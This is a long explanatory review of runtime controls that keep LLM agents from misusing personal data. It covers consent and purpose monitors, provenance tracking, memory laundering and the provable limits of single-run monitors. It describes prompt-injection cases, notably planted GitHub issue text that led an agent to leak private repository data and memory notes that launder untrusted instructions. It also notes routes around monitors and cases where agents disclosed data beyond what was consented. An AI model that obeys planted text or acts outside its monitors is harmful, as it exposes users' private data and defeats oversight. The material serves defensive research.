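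As written, the consent predicate also has two gaps. It requires an earlier consent for the same purpose, but not from the same person. That hardly matters when one customer talks to the agent, but when an employee asks it to email many customers, one customer's consent would cover them all. The second gap is that the predicate doesn't check whether consent was later withdrawn. Both gaps look easy to fix, since the trace could record who consented and when they withdrew.

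### How well C-Trace worked

Kahani and colleagues tested four agents, one each for the shop, an airline, a clinic and a bank that checks new customers' identities. Each agent faced 400 attack dialogues, 100 for each predicate. Half came from a program that reworded a few basic requests, and half opened with text from public collections of adversarial prompts. Every agent ran on OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, which they set up to comply with requests so that the results would reflect the monitor and not the model's caution.

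They compared C-Trace with a keyword filter that blocks sensitive fields and with Presidio, Microsoft's software for recognising personal data. Neither keeps track of earlier events. These are the percentages of attacks that succeeded against the shop, averaged over the two kinds of dialogue:

| Defence | No consent | Undeclared purpose | Excess data | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 59 | 90 | 50 |
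| Keyword filter | 100 | 58 | 0 | 47 |
| Presidio | 98 | 49 | 15 | 50 |
| C-Trace | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filters were good at catching excess data, which is visible in a single call, but bad at catching almost anything else. The keyword filter also blocked 98% of the bank's ordinary requests, because a bank needs identity documents. C-Trace stopped every violation across all four agents and blocked none of the harmless dialogues, even those in which users volunteered sensitive details. It took a median of 1.8 microseconds per event.

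The perfect scores assume that the extractor never makes a mistake. Kahani and colleagues say that C-Trace detects every violation by construction in this setting, so the scores confirm that its logic works, not that it would be perfect in use. When they hid each data category from the monitor with a probability of 10%, at most 12% of the violations of any type got through. With half the categories hidden, up to 60% of the violations after erasure got through. When they instead added false categories at the 10% rate, the monitor blocked up to 16% of harmless dialogues.

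No purpose violations got through at any noise level, but only because the noise affected data categories, not purposes. The experiment therefore didn't test what happens when the purposes are wrong.

Kahani and colleagues tested whether each predicate was necessary by switching them off one at a time. Without the consent predicate, every consent attack on the shop and the bank succeeded. Without the purpose limitation predicate, attacks using an undeclared purpose succeeded in 0% of dialogues at the shop, 1% at the airline, 9% at the bank and 19% at the clinic. The consent predicate still blocked most of these attacks, since nobody had consented to a purpose that the organisation never declared.

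### Rules about the order of events

Consent and erasure rules belong to a broader class of rules that restrict the order of an agent's actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each proposed tool call against everything the agent has done so far. One rule requires the agent to identify the user and confirm that an order is hers before opening it. If a call would break a rule, Agent-C makes the model generate another call.

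The tests of Agent-C simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Without Agent-C, the compliance rate was 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5. Agent-C raised both to 100%. The share of tasks completed also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5, though a task counted only if the agent had followed the rules. Rules about order apparently needn't prevent much useful work when the model can try again.

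Results are less encouraging when the history cannot contain approvals. Kekatos and colleagues checked recorded AgentDojo runs against five general rules, each of which forbids a type of risky action unless somebody has approved it. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. In AgentDojo the user sends only one message, at the start, so no approval can appear. A rule against transfers without approval therefore flags every transfer, which a keyword filter would do just as well. In a different benchmark, where simulated customers talk to the agent throughout, 52.5% of runs included explicit permission before the agent changed anything.

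The rules became more selective when the recordings contained useful history. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, flagging only payments to recipients who hadn't appeared in the account data lowered false alarms from 44% to 24%, but also lowered detection from 79.2% to 70%. An attacker can also tamper with the history. One planted line that looked like an account record made 94% of the flagged payments appear to go to a known recipient. Kekatos and colleagues stopped this by trusting only the results of lookups the agent itself had requested. C-Trace similarly ignores a user's claim to have consented.

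*AgentLTL* (2026) uses one rule language both to examine past runs and to block calls during new ones. With such a language, the shop could test a marketing rule on last month's runs before enforcing it.

### Rules inside database queries

All these monitors treat a database query as one tool call, even if it combines records from thousands of customers. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) puts the check in the database itself. A policy names the source tables, optionally a destination table, and a condition that each row of the result must meet. If a row fails, the database can drop it, change it or cancel the whole query.

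Their main example is an agent that prepares tax returns from card receipts. One policy requires every expense it records to come from a real receipt, and another stops it from claiming more than 50% of a meal's cost. They also suggest letting a doctor see customer profiles and health records separately but combine them only with a record of consent. Similarly, the shop could use its complaints table to help build a discount list, but only for customers who have agreed to marketing.

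The conditions apply to provenance, the record of which input rows contributed to each output row. Storing full provenance can make a query up to 10,000 times slower. Summers and Wu's software, Passant, instead rewrites the query so that the database computes only the information needed to check the policy while it computes the answer. For example, if a policy requires data from at least two people, the rewritten query counts the distinct people behind each total and discards any total that comes from only one person.

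On a standard set of business queries, Passant added almost no time on average across five database systems. In another test, Passant and GPT-5.2 each checked 1,000 updates, 30% of which broke a rule about how a record's status may change. Both classified every update correctly, but Passant was about a hundred times faster. The test used one simple rule, so it is better evidence about speed than about relative accuracy.

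Database rules can also catch a misuse that labels on addresses miss, where the agent uses the complaints only to choose who gets an offer. If one query uses the complaints to choose the recipients and fetches their addresses from the order records, the complaints are part of each row's provenance and the policy applies.

Passant checks queries one at a time, so its protection ends if the agent reads the complaints in one query, keeps the customers' numbers in its context window and puts them into a second query. The paper leaves sequences of agent actions to future work. Passant also doesn't cover negation, so a query for customers who have not complained could use the complaints to leave people out. An earlier paper, *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025), acknowledged that database provenance doesn't extend to agents that take many steps and use outside tools.

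### Policies over whole paths

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, offer a general framework for rules about sequences. They define a policy as a function

$$\pi_j(A,P_i,s^*,\Sigma)\to[0,1]$$

where $A$ is the agent, $P_i$ is its path so far, $s^*$ is the action it proposes, and $\Sigma$ is information shared across all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action would break policy $j$. Ordinary access control is a special case that ignores the path and the shared information. An instruction in a prompt isn't a policy in this sense, because it makes a bad path less likely without evaluating it.

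The shared information $\Sigma$ helps when no single agent's path contains the whole problem. For example, if the shop's support agent passed a complaint to its marketing agent, a policy could use $\Sigma$ to detect that support data had reached the marketing agent. Most policies need only a small summary of the path, such as whether a human has approved an action or how sensitive the data has been so far.

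A central monitor combines the results into the probability that at least one policy is broken:

$$v_i=1-\prod_j(1-\pi_j)$$

Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of about 0.65, so the monitor might block an action that scores low on every policy. Multiplying the scores also treats the policies as independent, which they often won't be. Kaptein and colleagues recognise that the scores need calibrating against real violations, and that the data for this doesn't yet exist. They report no experiments. The working system they describe comes from Kyvvu, a company two of them are affiliated with, and it treats the scores as measures of severity, not probabilities.

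Each agent has a registered purpose, but the example policy checks only that this field is filled in. An agent registered for "customer relations" would pass and could then use the address for anything the other policies allow.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) combines history with taint tracking. Before each action, its monitor checks a graph of the earlier events that led to that action. In one example, the monitor blocks an email because the graph shows both untrusted influence and a secret. A purpose label could propagate along the same graph.

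### The purpose written beside the tool

The main objection to C-Trace is that it checks the purpose assigned to the tool, which may not be the action's purpose. Suppose the agent notifies the customer that her parcel has arrived and adds a discount offer. The table assigns notifications to support, and the call contains only her email address and order number, so all four predicates pass.

Adding any purpose named in the request helps if an employee asks for a marketing message. It probably wouldn't help if she asked the agent to send recent complainants a voucher to thank them for their patience, and it certainly wouldn't if the model offered the voucher without being asked.

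The evaluation would not have counted such an email as a failure either, because the separate program that decided which attacks had succeeded read the same policy and purposes as the monitor. Kahani and colleagues partly addressed this by giving a language model the text of the GDPR and asking it to judge 251 of the violations independently. The model agreed with the program on 91% of those involving purpose limitation but only 71% of those involving consent. They attribute the lower figure to real ambiguity about when consent is required to use a support channel for something else, which is also the problem with the discount offer.

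A defender of the table can reply that no software observes purposes directly. The AUDIT algorithm, which compares a log with the best plans for a purpose, needs a model of the whole task and still can't prove compliance. A table records a human judgement in a short file that an auditor can read and correct, and a monitor applies it the same way every time. Kahani and colleagues say their predicates are one reasonable reading of the GDPR, and an organisation can replace them without changing the monitor.

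Pretschner and colleagues' idea of weakened obligations supports this reply. Violations of "don't use her address for marketing without consent" are hard to observe, so the shop enforces a weaker rule, "don't call the marketing tool with her address without consent". If the table is accurate, breaking the weaker rule always means breaking the original, so the monitor's alarms are worth acting on. But the original can be broken without breaking the weaker rule, so a run without alarms may still use her address for marketing without consent.

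An email tool limited to fixed delivery updates would narrow that gap, because the shop could accurately assign it to support in the table. If the shop assigned a free-text email tool to both support and marketing, C-Trace would block it for any customer who hadn't agreed to marketing, even for an apology.

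## How data loses its restrictions as it passes through tools and memory

Labels, capabilities and usage rules all depend on accurate records of where data came from and what has happened to it. If a step strips a label or misstates a source, later checks still run but may let through data they should have stopped. Researchers call this laundering. The term also covers influence, because an agent can act on data without copying it.

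The word suggests a culprit, but often there isn't one. An agent may reword, store and reuse data in the course of ordinary work, and the restriction drops off on the way. Each kind of loss can happen as an attack or as ordinary drift:

| What is lost | Attack | Drift with no attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The original wording | Planted text gets the agent to describe a customer in words that a filter won't recognise | The agent summarises complaints for a weekly report |
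| The source of a memory | The agent remembers a seller's note as shop policy | "Email me when you find it" becomes "likes to hear from us by email" |
| The secrecy of a restricted record | Planted text makes the agent test which records it can't open | A marketing agent is refused a complaint record and concludes that the customer complained |
| The label, at a tool that ignores it | A stranger's text leads the agent to move private files somewhere public | The agent saves complaints in a spreadsheet, and a marketing agent opens it |
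| The check itself | Planted text leads the agent to send data over a connection that nobody monitors | The agent writes a script that emails customers directly |

The distinction between attacks and drift affects the choice of defence. Integrity labels help against attacks but do little about drift, where everyone involved is trusted and doing their job, as in the case of the discount email.

### Rewording

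Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, describe the loss of restrictions through rewording as semantic laundering. If $T(t)$ is the set of restrictions on a text $t$, and $\phi$ is a model's rewriting of it, laundering occurs when

$$T(\phi(t))\subsetneq T(t)$$

so at least one restriction has gone although the meaning survives. In their example, an engineering agent records a bug fix in a secret project. One rewriting replaces the project's name with a general description, and the next mentions only better login security. A filter that searches for the codename then finds nothing to block.

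Wu and Gong wrote 200 scenarios set in an imaginary company, 160 of which break one of the company's rules. A keyword filter caught 48% of the violations. GPT-5.4, judging each action by itself, caught 74%. Wu and Gong's system, Distributed Sentinel, caught 96%.

Distributed Sentinel runs a companion program beside each agent. When an engineering agent sends a message to a marketing agent, the engineering companion attaches a signed token that points to the record behind the message. The token stays the same even if the marketing agent rewords the message. Before an email leaves the company, the marketing companion queries the engineering companion about whether data from that record may be sent outside, and receives only a yes or a no. Without the tokens, the system's F1 score fell from 0.95 to 0.53.

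The published rates imply that Distributed Sentinel also blocked 11 of the 40 legitimate scenarios, while the keyword filter and GPT-5.4 blocked none. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) treats the trade-off between lost labels and label creep as an open research problem. Distributed Sentinel uses a small language model to work out which records a message refers to, so a mistake at that step could attach the wrong restrictions from the start.

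The other published approach is to compare meanings instead of words. In the benchmark that Cai and colleagues built for NeuroTaint, detecting 85 of the 200 real influences required this comparison, and the tool found 75 of them.

Wu and Gong also tested eight models on their scenarios without any enforcement. Each agent knew its own department's rules but not those of other departments. The models broke a rule in 14% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 98% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the risky cases, mostly when data passed between departments. Even if newer models are more careful, they can't follow rules they haven't been given. The marketing agent receives the same message whether or not engineering has restricted the project, so a check that uses only marketing's information can't detect the restriction.

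### Memories that change their source

Agents with long-term memory often store short, model-written notes instead of whole conversations, and a note can misstate where its contents came from. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the contents came from an outsider. In one task, the agent reads a web page that recommends a procedure, and the model writing the notes records the procedure as the user's own. In a later task, the agent finds the note and follows the procedure on the mistaken assumption that the user wants it.

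One study measured how often a memory note made outside text look like the user's history or approval, and how often the agent then took an unauthorised action. When the small model Qwen2.5-3B wrote the notes for tasks based on AgentDojo, the first figure was 99% and the second 8.3%. Counting only the actions would have made this memory look fairly safe. When a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, wrote the notes, 93% of the attacks succeeded on a set of artificial tasks.

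Filters did badly because condensing a text also removes its suspicious wording. In the main tests, a prompt-injection filter did no better than no defence. Asking a model to infer the source from the note didn't work either. A strict version blocked every legitimate action, and a lenient one let through 98% of the attacks.

Xu and colleagues propose a rule that a summary may preserve information but may not raise its authority. For a claim $q$ in a memory, supported by observations $o_1,\dots,o_n$,

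$$\text{authority}(q)\le\min_i\,\text{authority}(o_i)$$

unless the user has confirmed that particular action on that particular target. Their software, PPMF, enforces this outside the model. The platform records where each observation came from, so a note claiming that the user approved something has no effect by itself. Before a tool call, ordinary code finds the memories that support its arguments and compares the least trusted of them with the risk of the action. Content from outside is enough to justify reading something. A purchase, a message or a password change needs a recorded confirmation from the user.

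PPMF blocked every unauthorised high-risk action when its records were accurate, and it allowed every confirmed action in the main comparison. These perfect scores mostly confirm that the rule works as designed, and each group contained at most 24 legitimate cases. Tests with damaged records are more informative. When 20% of the source records were missing, the attacks still failed, but the success rate for legitimate actions fell to 81%. Attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time when 10% of confirmations were forged, and 11.2% of the time when 10% of the risk ratings were too low.

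PPMF therefore needs records that an attacker can't alter. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found that they rarely report records that reveal tampering. Such records would show that a note hasn't changed since a model wrote it, but not that the note was right. The tests of PPMF also covered only a single agent, so they don't show what happens when several agents share a memory. A false note is harder to remove from a shared memory once other agents have copied it.

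When an agent saves a note, the platform has to store the source record with it. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, an agent saves a financial forecast and uses it in a report three days later. Their baseline modelled on Fides missed the connection because its labels lasted only for the session.

PPMF would allow the discount email because it tracks who a memory came from but not what the data was for. If each note also kept the purpose labels of its sources, the memory could record that the customer likes to hear from the shop by email, and her address would still be restricted to support.

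### What a refusal gives away

An access check can leak information even when it correctly blocks a request. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that tries to read a salary record and is refused. The refusal may reveal that the record exists and is protected, and the agent can pass that on in a later message. Taint tracking misses this leak because no protected data entered the context window to be labeled.

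Widely used products give refusals that reveal the existence of a restricted record. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test in which Microsoft's Copilot assistant was asked about a fictitious project mentioned in a confidential email. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the contents. The tester learned nothing new because he had written the email himself, but the same reply would tell another user that a record exists, which may be the only thing that needs to stay secret.

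Chinaei's defence, ARM, keeps a graph of the run that includes refused calls as well as successful ones. It links each refusal to the next tool call and blocks that call because the refusal may have influenced it. Chinaei tested ARM without a language model on three hand-built scenarios, only one of which involved a refusal. ARM blocked all three attacks, while a deliberately simple baseline that checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the run missed them all. These tests show that software can represent the influence of a refusal, but they provide almost no evidence of how often ARM would be right in practice.

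Chinaei acknowledges that ARM may block harmless calls and miss influence that emerges several steps later. As the algorithm is written, a blocked call also counts as a refusal, so one innocent mistake could stop the agent from doing anything else. Agent-C, by contrast, raised completion rates by having the model retry after a blocked call.

The shop could take a simpler precaution and return the same reply whether a record is restricted or doesn't exist. The marketing agent would then learn much less from a refusal, but it also couldn't tell an employee why its request failed.

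### Tools and agents that drop labels

In another of Chinaei's scenarios, text from an untrusted email passes through a formatting tool before the agent sends it on. The baseline treated the formatting tool as the source and allowed the message. ARM traced the text back to the email and blocked the message. The remaining scenario involved a contact record with a trustworthy name and an untrustworthy address. ARM could treat the two fields differently, but only because somebody had labelled them separately.

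For tools that don't report labels, Microsoft suggests assuming that anything in a call may affect the result, so that the output inherits every label on the input. This works for a tool that reformats text, but not for one that stores it. If the support agent saves complaints in a spreadsheet and a marketing agent opens it the next day, nothing in the second call indicates where the contents came from. Either the spreadsheet has to keep the labels, or the software that controls access to it has to record what was saved there.

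The best-known demonstration of what happens without labels is Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). It describes an agent that used GitHub's own Model Context Protocol server to connect to GitHub, where programmers store and share code in public or private repositories. The owner of several repositories asked the agent to look at the open issues in a public one. Issues are reports that anybody can post, and one of them contained planted text. The agent then copied details from the owner's private repositories, including a salary, into a public proposal to change the code.

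Invariant Labs staged this with demonstration repositories, so it isn't evidence of a real theft. No tool had been compromised. The agent was allowed to read the private repositories and write to the public one. GitHub recorded which repositories were private, but the text entered the agent's context window without that information. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub couldn't fix the problem by patching the server, because the fault lay in how the parts fitted together. The client they used asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but many people choose to allow every call and stop checking them.

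Invariant Labs recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session. That prevents the leak, but it also prevents ordinary work that involves two repositories. In December 2025, GitHub (2025) added an optional mode that hides issues and comments in public repositories written by people without permission to change the code, and began removing hidden text by default. The optional mode blocks this attack, but hearing from outsiders is much of the reason for having public issues. Removing hidden text doesn't help if the planted instruction is in plain sight. Neither GitHub measure tracks private data after the agent has read it. Microsoft and GitHub's experimental labels are meant to do that.

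Microsoft has had to fix comparable flaws in 365 Copilot. Fortune (2025) reported that the security firm Aim Security had found a flaw, EchoLeak, that bypassed the protections meant to keep each user's files private. Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected. A year later, according to the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), the security firm Varonis found another flaw, which put emails and authentication codes at risk. Microsoft also patched this flaw. Two such flaws in one product suggest that fixing them one at a time doesn't remove the underlying weakness.

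### Actions the control never sees

A monitor can check only the actions that pass through it. C-Trace stopped every use for an undeclared purpose in its tests, but every action in those tests reached the monitor. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, examined how far this holds for controls in general. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, and worked out which of them a control could check in each of eight designs, one of which had no control at all. Four of the designs show the range:

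| Where the control sits | Paths it checks | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tools reached over the web protocol HTTP | 1 | The contents of the tool call |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with other network connections blocked | 3, plus 1 blocked | The contents of the tool call |
| Inside the agent's harness | 5 | The tool, its arguments and the session |
| In the kernel, the core of the operating system | 13 | Files, network addresses and processes |

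The counts exclude paths that a control checks only under some setups. Five paths escape every design except the one in the kernel. For example, a tool's own code can open a file directly, a background process can keep running after the call that started it, and an agent can hand a job to a scheduler to run later. Combining a gateway with checks inside the harness covers none of the five.

Toyoda and colleagues then ran 15 fixed actions and compared each control's log with what a sensor in the kernel had recorded. Together, a gateway and harness checks checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, such as writing files and starting processes, went ahead unchecked. ActPlane, a real product that works in the kernel, checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls. The 13 paths in the table are therefore an upper limit that depends on which events a product monitors.

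Those runs covered only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the other 11 come from analysis alone. "Checked" means only that the action passed through the control, not that the resulting decision was correct.

A control in the kernel covers the most activity but has the least information about its purpose. It can detect that a program opened the customer file, but not whether it did so for support or for marketing. The shop might do better to remove ways of acting outside the harness than to monitor them all. A support agent that can't run code or open its own network connections has far fewer ways to do so, and the harness can identify which tool the agent is using and for which task.

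### Labels that a product ignored

A label can also stay on the data and still fail because one route to the data doesn't check it. Companies that use Microsoft 365 can label an email as confidential and set a policy that stops Copilot from processing it. On 21 January 2026, customers began to report that Copilot Chat was using such emails. Office 365 for IT Pros quotes Microsoft's explanation, a "code issue" that affected messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seem to have been unaffected. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

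There was no attacker, and nobody had removed the labels. According to DIGIT, Microsoft said the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That may well be true, but the policy restricted what Copilot could do with emails its user was already allowed to read, and Copilot broke that restriction.

### Why every route has to take part

The defences against laundering protect different parts of the data's path. Somebody has to label the data correctly when it enters, and every tool, agent and memory store has to keep the label. Every route by which data can leave or have an effect needs a check that reads the label. Distributed Sentinel can't protect a message sent by an agent that has no companion program, and PPMF can't restore a source that the platform never recorded. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests the whole path,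 so good results for individual parts don't show how well a complete system would prevent laundering.

An operator can make gaps less dangerous by treating missing information as a restriction. PPMF gives a memory without a source record the lowest level of trust. The shop could similarly block all tasks from using unlabelled customer data, and could treat any tool that drops labels as an outside recipient and send it only unrestricted data. The support agent could then no longer save complaints in the spreadsheet. Each tool or store that doesn't keep labels would prevent some useful work, as missing source records did in the tests of PPMF.

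## Purpose violations that no single run reveals

Even if every tool and memory store kept its labels, an agent could use data for the wrong purpose and leave no sign of it in the record of a run. Suppose the shop's marketing agent reads the complaints and omits the customers who wrote them from a discount list. Every address on the list is permitted, and none of the text comes from a complaint. To find out whether the complaints affected the list, someone would have to know what list the agent would have produced without them.

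*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves that no monitor can catch violations of this kind if it looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm, however good the model or rules behind it.

### The scheduling assistant

In their example, a user asks an assistant to find a time for a team meeting next week and allows it to share when she is free or busy. The assistant may choose a slot because it is free. It may not let its choice depend on why other slots are busy, although it can see the reasons in her calendar. Now compare two runs:

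| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Find a time for a team meeting | The same |
| Free and busy slots | The same | The same |
| Reason one slot is busy | Ordinary meeting | Confidential interview |
| Slot the assistant offers | 10 | 11 |

Neither run looks wrong by itself, because in each the assistant read the calendar, offered a free slot and gave no reasons. But only the reason differed between the runs, and the assistant offered a different slot. If the assistant is deterministic, the reason must have affected its choice. A colleague who knew how it chooses slots could then learn something about the interview from the one it offered.

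To state the rule precisely, let $q(t)$ be the request in run $t$, $h(t)$ the private data that the assistant can read, and $o(t)$ what it discloses. The function $D$ reduces the private data to the authorised view, which here is the list of free and busy slots. The function $\alpha$ keeps the parts of the disclosure that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered, the recipient and any reason given, and ignores the rest. For every pair of runs $t$ and $t'$, the rule requires

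$$q(t)=q(t')\ \land\ D(h(t))=D(h(t'))\ \Rightarrow\ \alpha(o(t))=\alpha(o(t'))$$

This means that any two runs with the same request and the same authorised view must disclose the same things. Noninterference is the stricter case in which the authorised view is empty. For the shop's discount list, $D$ might keep purchases and consent to marketing but drop complaints, while $\alpha$ would keep the recipients and the offer each one gets.

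### Rules about runs and rules about systems

The shop's rule against marketing to addresses from support conversations is different, because a single trace can show a violation. A trace that contains the support conversation and the marketing email but no consent is enough, without comparing it to other runs. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls this kind of rule a trace property and defines it as a set of acceptable traces. A system complies if all its traces are in the set.

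A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, so it specifies which whole systems are acceptable. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples limits a service's mean response time over all its runs to one second. A three-second response may be fine if most others are fast, so nobody can judge it without knowing the other response times.

Some hyperproperties are easier to check than a mean, because a few traces are enough to prove a violation. A hyperproperty is $k$-safety if every violation can be proved with at most $k$ finite traces. For example, a system might split a secret into five shares and be forbidden to output all five across its runs. If five runs each output a different share, all five traces are needed to prove that the system broke the rule. The scheduling rule is 2-safety, because runs A and B together are enough to prove a violation.

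### Why the monitor finds nothing

The proof is short, and each step is easy to check:

1. An agent breaks the rule only if two of its runs agree on the request and the authorised view but disclose different things.
2. Every run discloses the same things as itself, so an agent that could only ever produce that one run would comply.
3. The monitor sees one run and has to decide from that run alone.
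4. If the monitor flagged a run that a compliant agent could have produced, it would sometimes raise a false alarm.
5. A compliant agent could have produced any run whatsoever, so a monitor that never raises false alarms can never flag anything.

This result holds even if the monitor can read every label, argument and earlier event in the run. Any single-run monitor that catches such a violation must therefore also flag some compliant run. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proves a related limit for software that checks actions before they happen. If such software never blocks a compliant run, it can enforce only rules whose violations are visible in a finite part of one run.

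The proof matters only where the authorised view leaves the agent some choice. If the user told the assistant to list every free slot in order, two runs with the same free slots would have to contain the same list. An ordinary monitor could then detect a violation from a single run by comparing its list with the calendar. Removing the agent's discretion is therefore an easy solution where people can accept it, though the user may not want to offer her colleagues every free hour.

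### What existing monitors can observe

Pandey and colleagues sorted authorisation failures into eight kinds, including acting outside the user's task, exceeding her consent and the purpose violation in the scheduling example. They then examined six published designs, among them CaMeL and Fides:

| Design | What it observes | Kinds of failure covered |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval of each tool call | The current action | 0 |
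| Task Shield | Whether each action fits the user's task | 1 |
| RTBAS | Taint and dependencies | 3 |
| CaMeL | Data flow, control flow and capabilities | 5 |
| Fides | Labels for trust and readers | 7 |
| SAFEFLOW | Labels and provenance | 7 |

All six designs miss the purpose violation. Pandey and colleagues read the designs but didn't run the software, and they credited each design with the most it could plausibly observe. A real product could do worse because of a bug. By their theorem, a product could do better on the purpose violation only by comparing runs or accepting false alarms, so the table is mainly evidence that none of the six compares runs. The result was expected for Fides, because its designers had already said that it doesn't control implicit flows.

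Some defences compare runs to detect prompt injection. *MELON* (2025) runs an agent a second time with the user's request masked. If the agent makes a similar tool call in both runs, the call probably came from planted text rather than the user. *AttriGuard* (2026) checks an agent's actions against those of a shadow agent and blocks harmful ones that neither the shadow agent's actions nor the user's task supports. These defences show that running an agent twice is feasible. A purpose monitor would instead have to vary the data that the purpose doesn't authorise.

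Pandey and colleagues also reproduced the two scheduling runs in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. Their guard checked tool permissions, purpose labels, provenance and consent, and it allowed all three steps in both runs. They point out that an agent might offer a different slot because of a harmless tie-break, a deliberate choice or a planted instruction, and the guard can't tell these causes apart.

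### Models as judges

Nine language models then judged the violating runs one action at a time, in 30 trials each (ten versions of the scheduling scenario, each repeated three times). Eight never blocked anything. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in 3 trials, but it also blocked one in a harmless control, so it was probably slightly more prone to blocking in general. All nine blocked an obvious violation, in which the agent forwarded material to an outsider, in 30 of 30 trials.

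When the same models saw both runs together, eight of them flagged the violation in all 30 trials, while Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. The second run clearly gave the models information they needed. But Pandey and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for the paired test, and a model that flagged every pair would also have scored 30 out of 30.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, fills that hole with a similar experiment that counts false alarms. A service shared by several customers answers a request for a personal detail, either with the right value or with another customer's. The two kinds of answer look equally plausible. Xu measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks a monitor blocks and the share of clean answers it approves, so guessing scores 50%:

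| What the monitor had | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% |
| One run, with instructions to imagine a second and compare them | 50.4% |
| Two real runs, with no rule for comparing them | 65.8% |
| Two real runs and a rule for comparing them | 90.0% |

Imagining the second run didn't help the models, because they usually repeated the value they had already seen. Their imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. An operator therefore can't replace the second run with a longer prompt or a monitor that reasons more carefully. The operator also has to give the monitor a rule for what to compare, since models that had both runs but no rule missed much of the difference.

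### No leak from Claude Sonnet 4.6

Agents don't necessarily commit the violations that a monitor would miss. Pandey and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the scheduling assistant in 80 runs, keeping the free and busy slots the same and varying only the hidden reason. They found no leaks, so with 95% confidence the leak rate on this task is at most 3.7%.

The researchers' first analysis reported a leak that looked statistically solid. When they read the raw outputs, they found that the model had offered identical slots whatever the reason. Their software had counted a particular word, and the phrasing happened to differ between the two conditions, which produced the apparent leak. They withdrew the finding but usefully described it in the paper, since any company comparing runs could make the same mistake. A difference between two outputs is a violation only if it concerns something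 the policy restricts.

The result is encouraging, but it covers only one model on one task. An operator can't assume the next model will behave as well, and a single-run monitor couldn't warn the operator if it behaved worse.

### Too much disclosure within one run

Pandey and colleagues found a failure that agents do commit but that an ordinary monitor can catch. In a calendar task, the user consented to disclosure only up to a total limit. Each of the agent's actions was permitted, but together they could exceed that limit. Qwen3-30B, a small open-weight model, exceeded it in 22 of 60 runs.

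A guard that checked whether each action fitted the declared purpose barely helped, and 20 of 60 runs still failed. A guard that added up what the agent had disclosed so far eliminated the failures and blocked none of the 60 harmless control runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

Usage control can handle this, so a company that finds its agents disclosing too much should check whether a running total would solve the problem before paying for second runs. A running total wouldn't help with the scheduling assistant, which offers one free slot in either run.

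### Who specifies the authorised view

The rule depends on $D$ and $\alpha$, and somebody has to choose them. This is easy for the scheduling assistant because the user said what it could share. Most requests are less clear. According to *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026), one unsolved difficulty in data minimisation is working out what data a task needs when the user has described the task in ordinary language.

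Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that specifying the two functions for a realistic workflow can take a lot of human judgement. They point out that the theorem holds for every choice of $D$ and $\alpha$, but that doesn't help the person who has to choose. If the shop mistakenly leaves complaints out of the authorised view for writing apologies, comparing runs will flag every apology that responds to what the customer said. If it mistakenly includes them in the view for the discount list, comparing runs will never detect that the list misuses complaints.

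The rule also covers only one idea of purpose, based on what a disclosure depends on, whereas the planning definition concerns what an action is meant to achieve. The theorem doesn't rule out finding a violation of the planning definition in a single log, as the AUDIT algorithm does. But AUDIT would probably not help here, because offering slot 10 and offering slot 11 are equally good ways to arrange a meeting. Pandey and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary and leave open how to reconcile them.

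### How much depends on never raising a false alarm

The theorem's most demanding premise is that the monitor never raises a false alarm. Suppose the assistant writes that the user can't meet at three because she has a confidential interview. Any sensible monitor would flag the message, and it would almost never be wrong. But that run alone doesn't break the rule, since an assistant that wrote the same sentence every week, whatever was in the calendar, would comply. A monitor that flags the message could therefore raise a false alarm, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

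Xu therefore replaces the yes-or-no result with a scale. If $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the probability distributions of single runs from a clean system and a leaking one, every single-run monitor satisfies

$$\text{balanced accuracy}\le\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)$$

where the total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}$ is 0 if the two systems produce runs with the same probabilities and 1 if they never produce the same run. At 0, no monitor can do better than guessing. At 1, a perfect monitor is possible. The interview message is close to 1, while the choice between two free slots may be close to 0.

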